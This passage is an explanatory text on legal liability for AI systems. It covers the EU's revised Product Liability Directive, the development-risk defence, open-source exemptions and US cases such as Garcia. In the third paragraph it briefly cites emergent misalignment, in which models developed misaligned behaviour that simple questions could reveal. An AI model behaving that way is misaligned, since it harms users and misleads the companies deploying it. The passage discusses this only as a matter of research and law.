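The European Union has gone further towards liability without fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, gives member states until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, and covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

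Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the explanatory text, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer also stays responsible for defects that arise from later updates under its control. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

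Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. In general, they are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. It does not cover a defect that the manufacturer merely failed to expect. Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who found it, but eight simple questions were enough to reveal it. A company that had never asked such questions might therefore struggle to use this defence.

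The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover discrimination that causes none of these harms, so someone in Mobley's position would need to rely on other laws. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI.

### The author of a general method

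None of these rules makes someone liable merely for inventing a learning algorithm. The directive treats source code on its own as information rather than a product, and it exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for defects in that product. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model and puts it on the market can also count as a manufacturer, and this may include some companies that fine-tune models.

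In the American cases, the defendant closest to a model's origins has been Google, in *Garcia*. Google did not run the app, but it remained a defendant because Garcia claimed it had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. That claim concerned Google's help to a particular company. Garcia also sued Noam Shazeer as a founder of Character Technologies. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, but publishing that design did not make him answerable for every chatbot that uses it.

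This boundary fits Hilbert's grading, since the author of a general method can foresee few of the harms. Authors who know of a dangerous weakness in their method may still have a moral duty to publish a warning, even if no court would hold them liable for omitting it. A hospital that uses an unmodified model is not its manufacturer either, but it can be negligent if it ignores such a warning.
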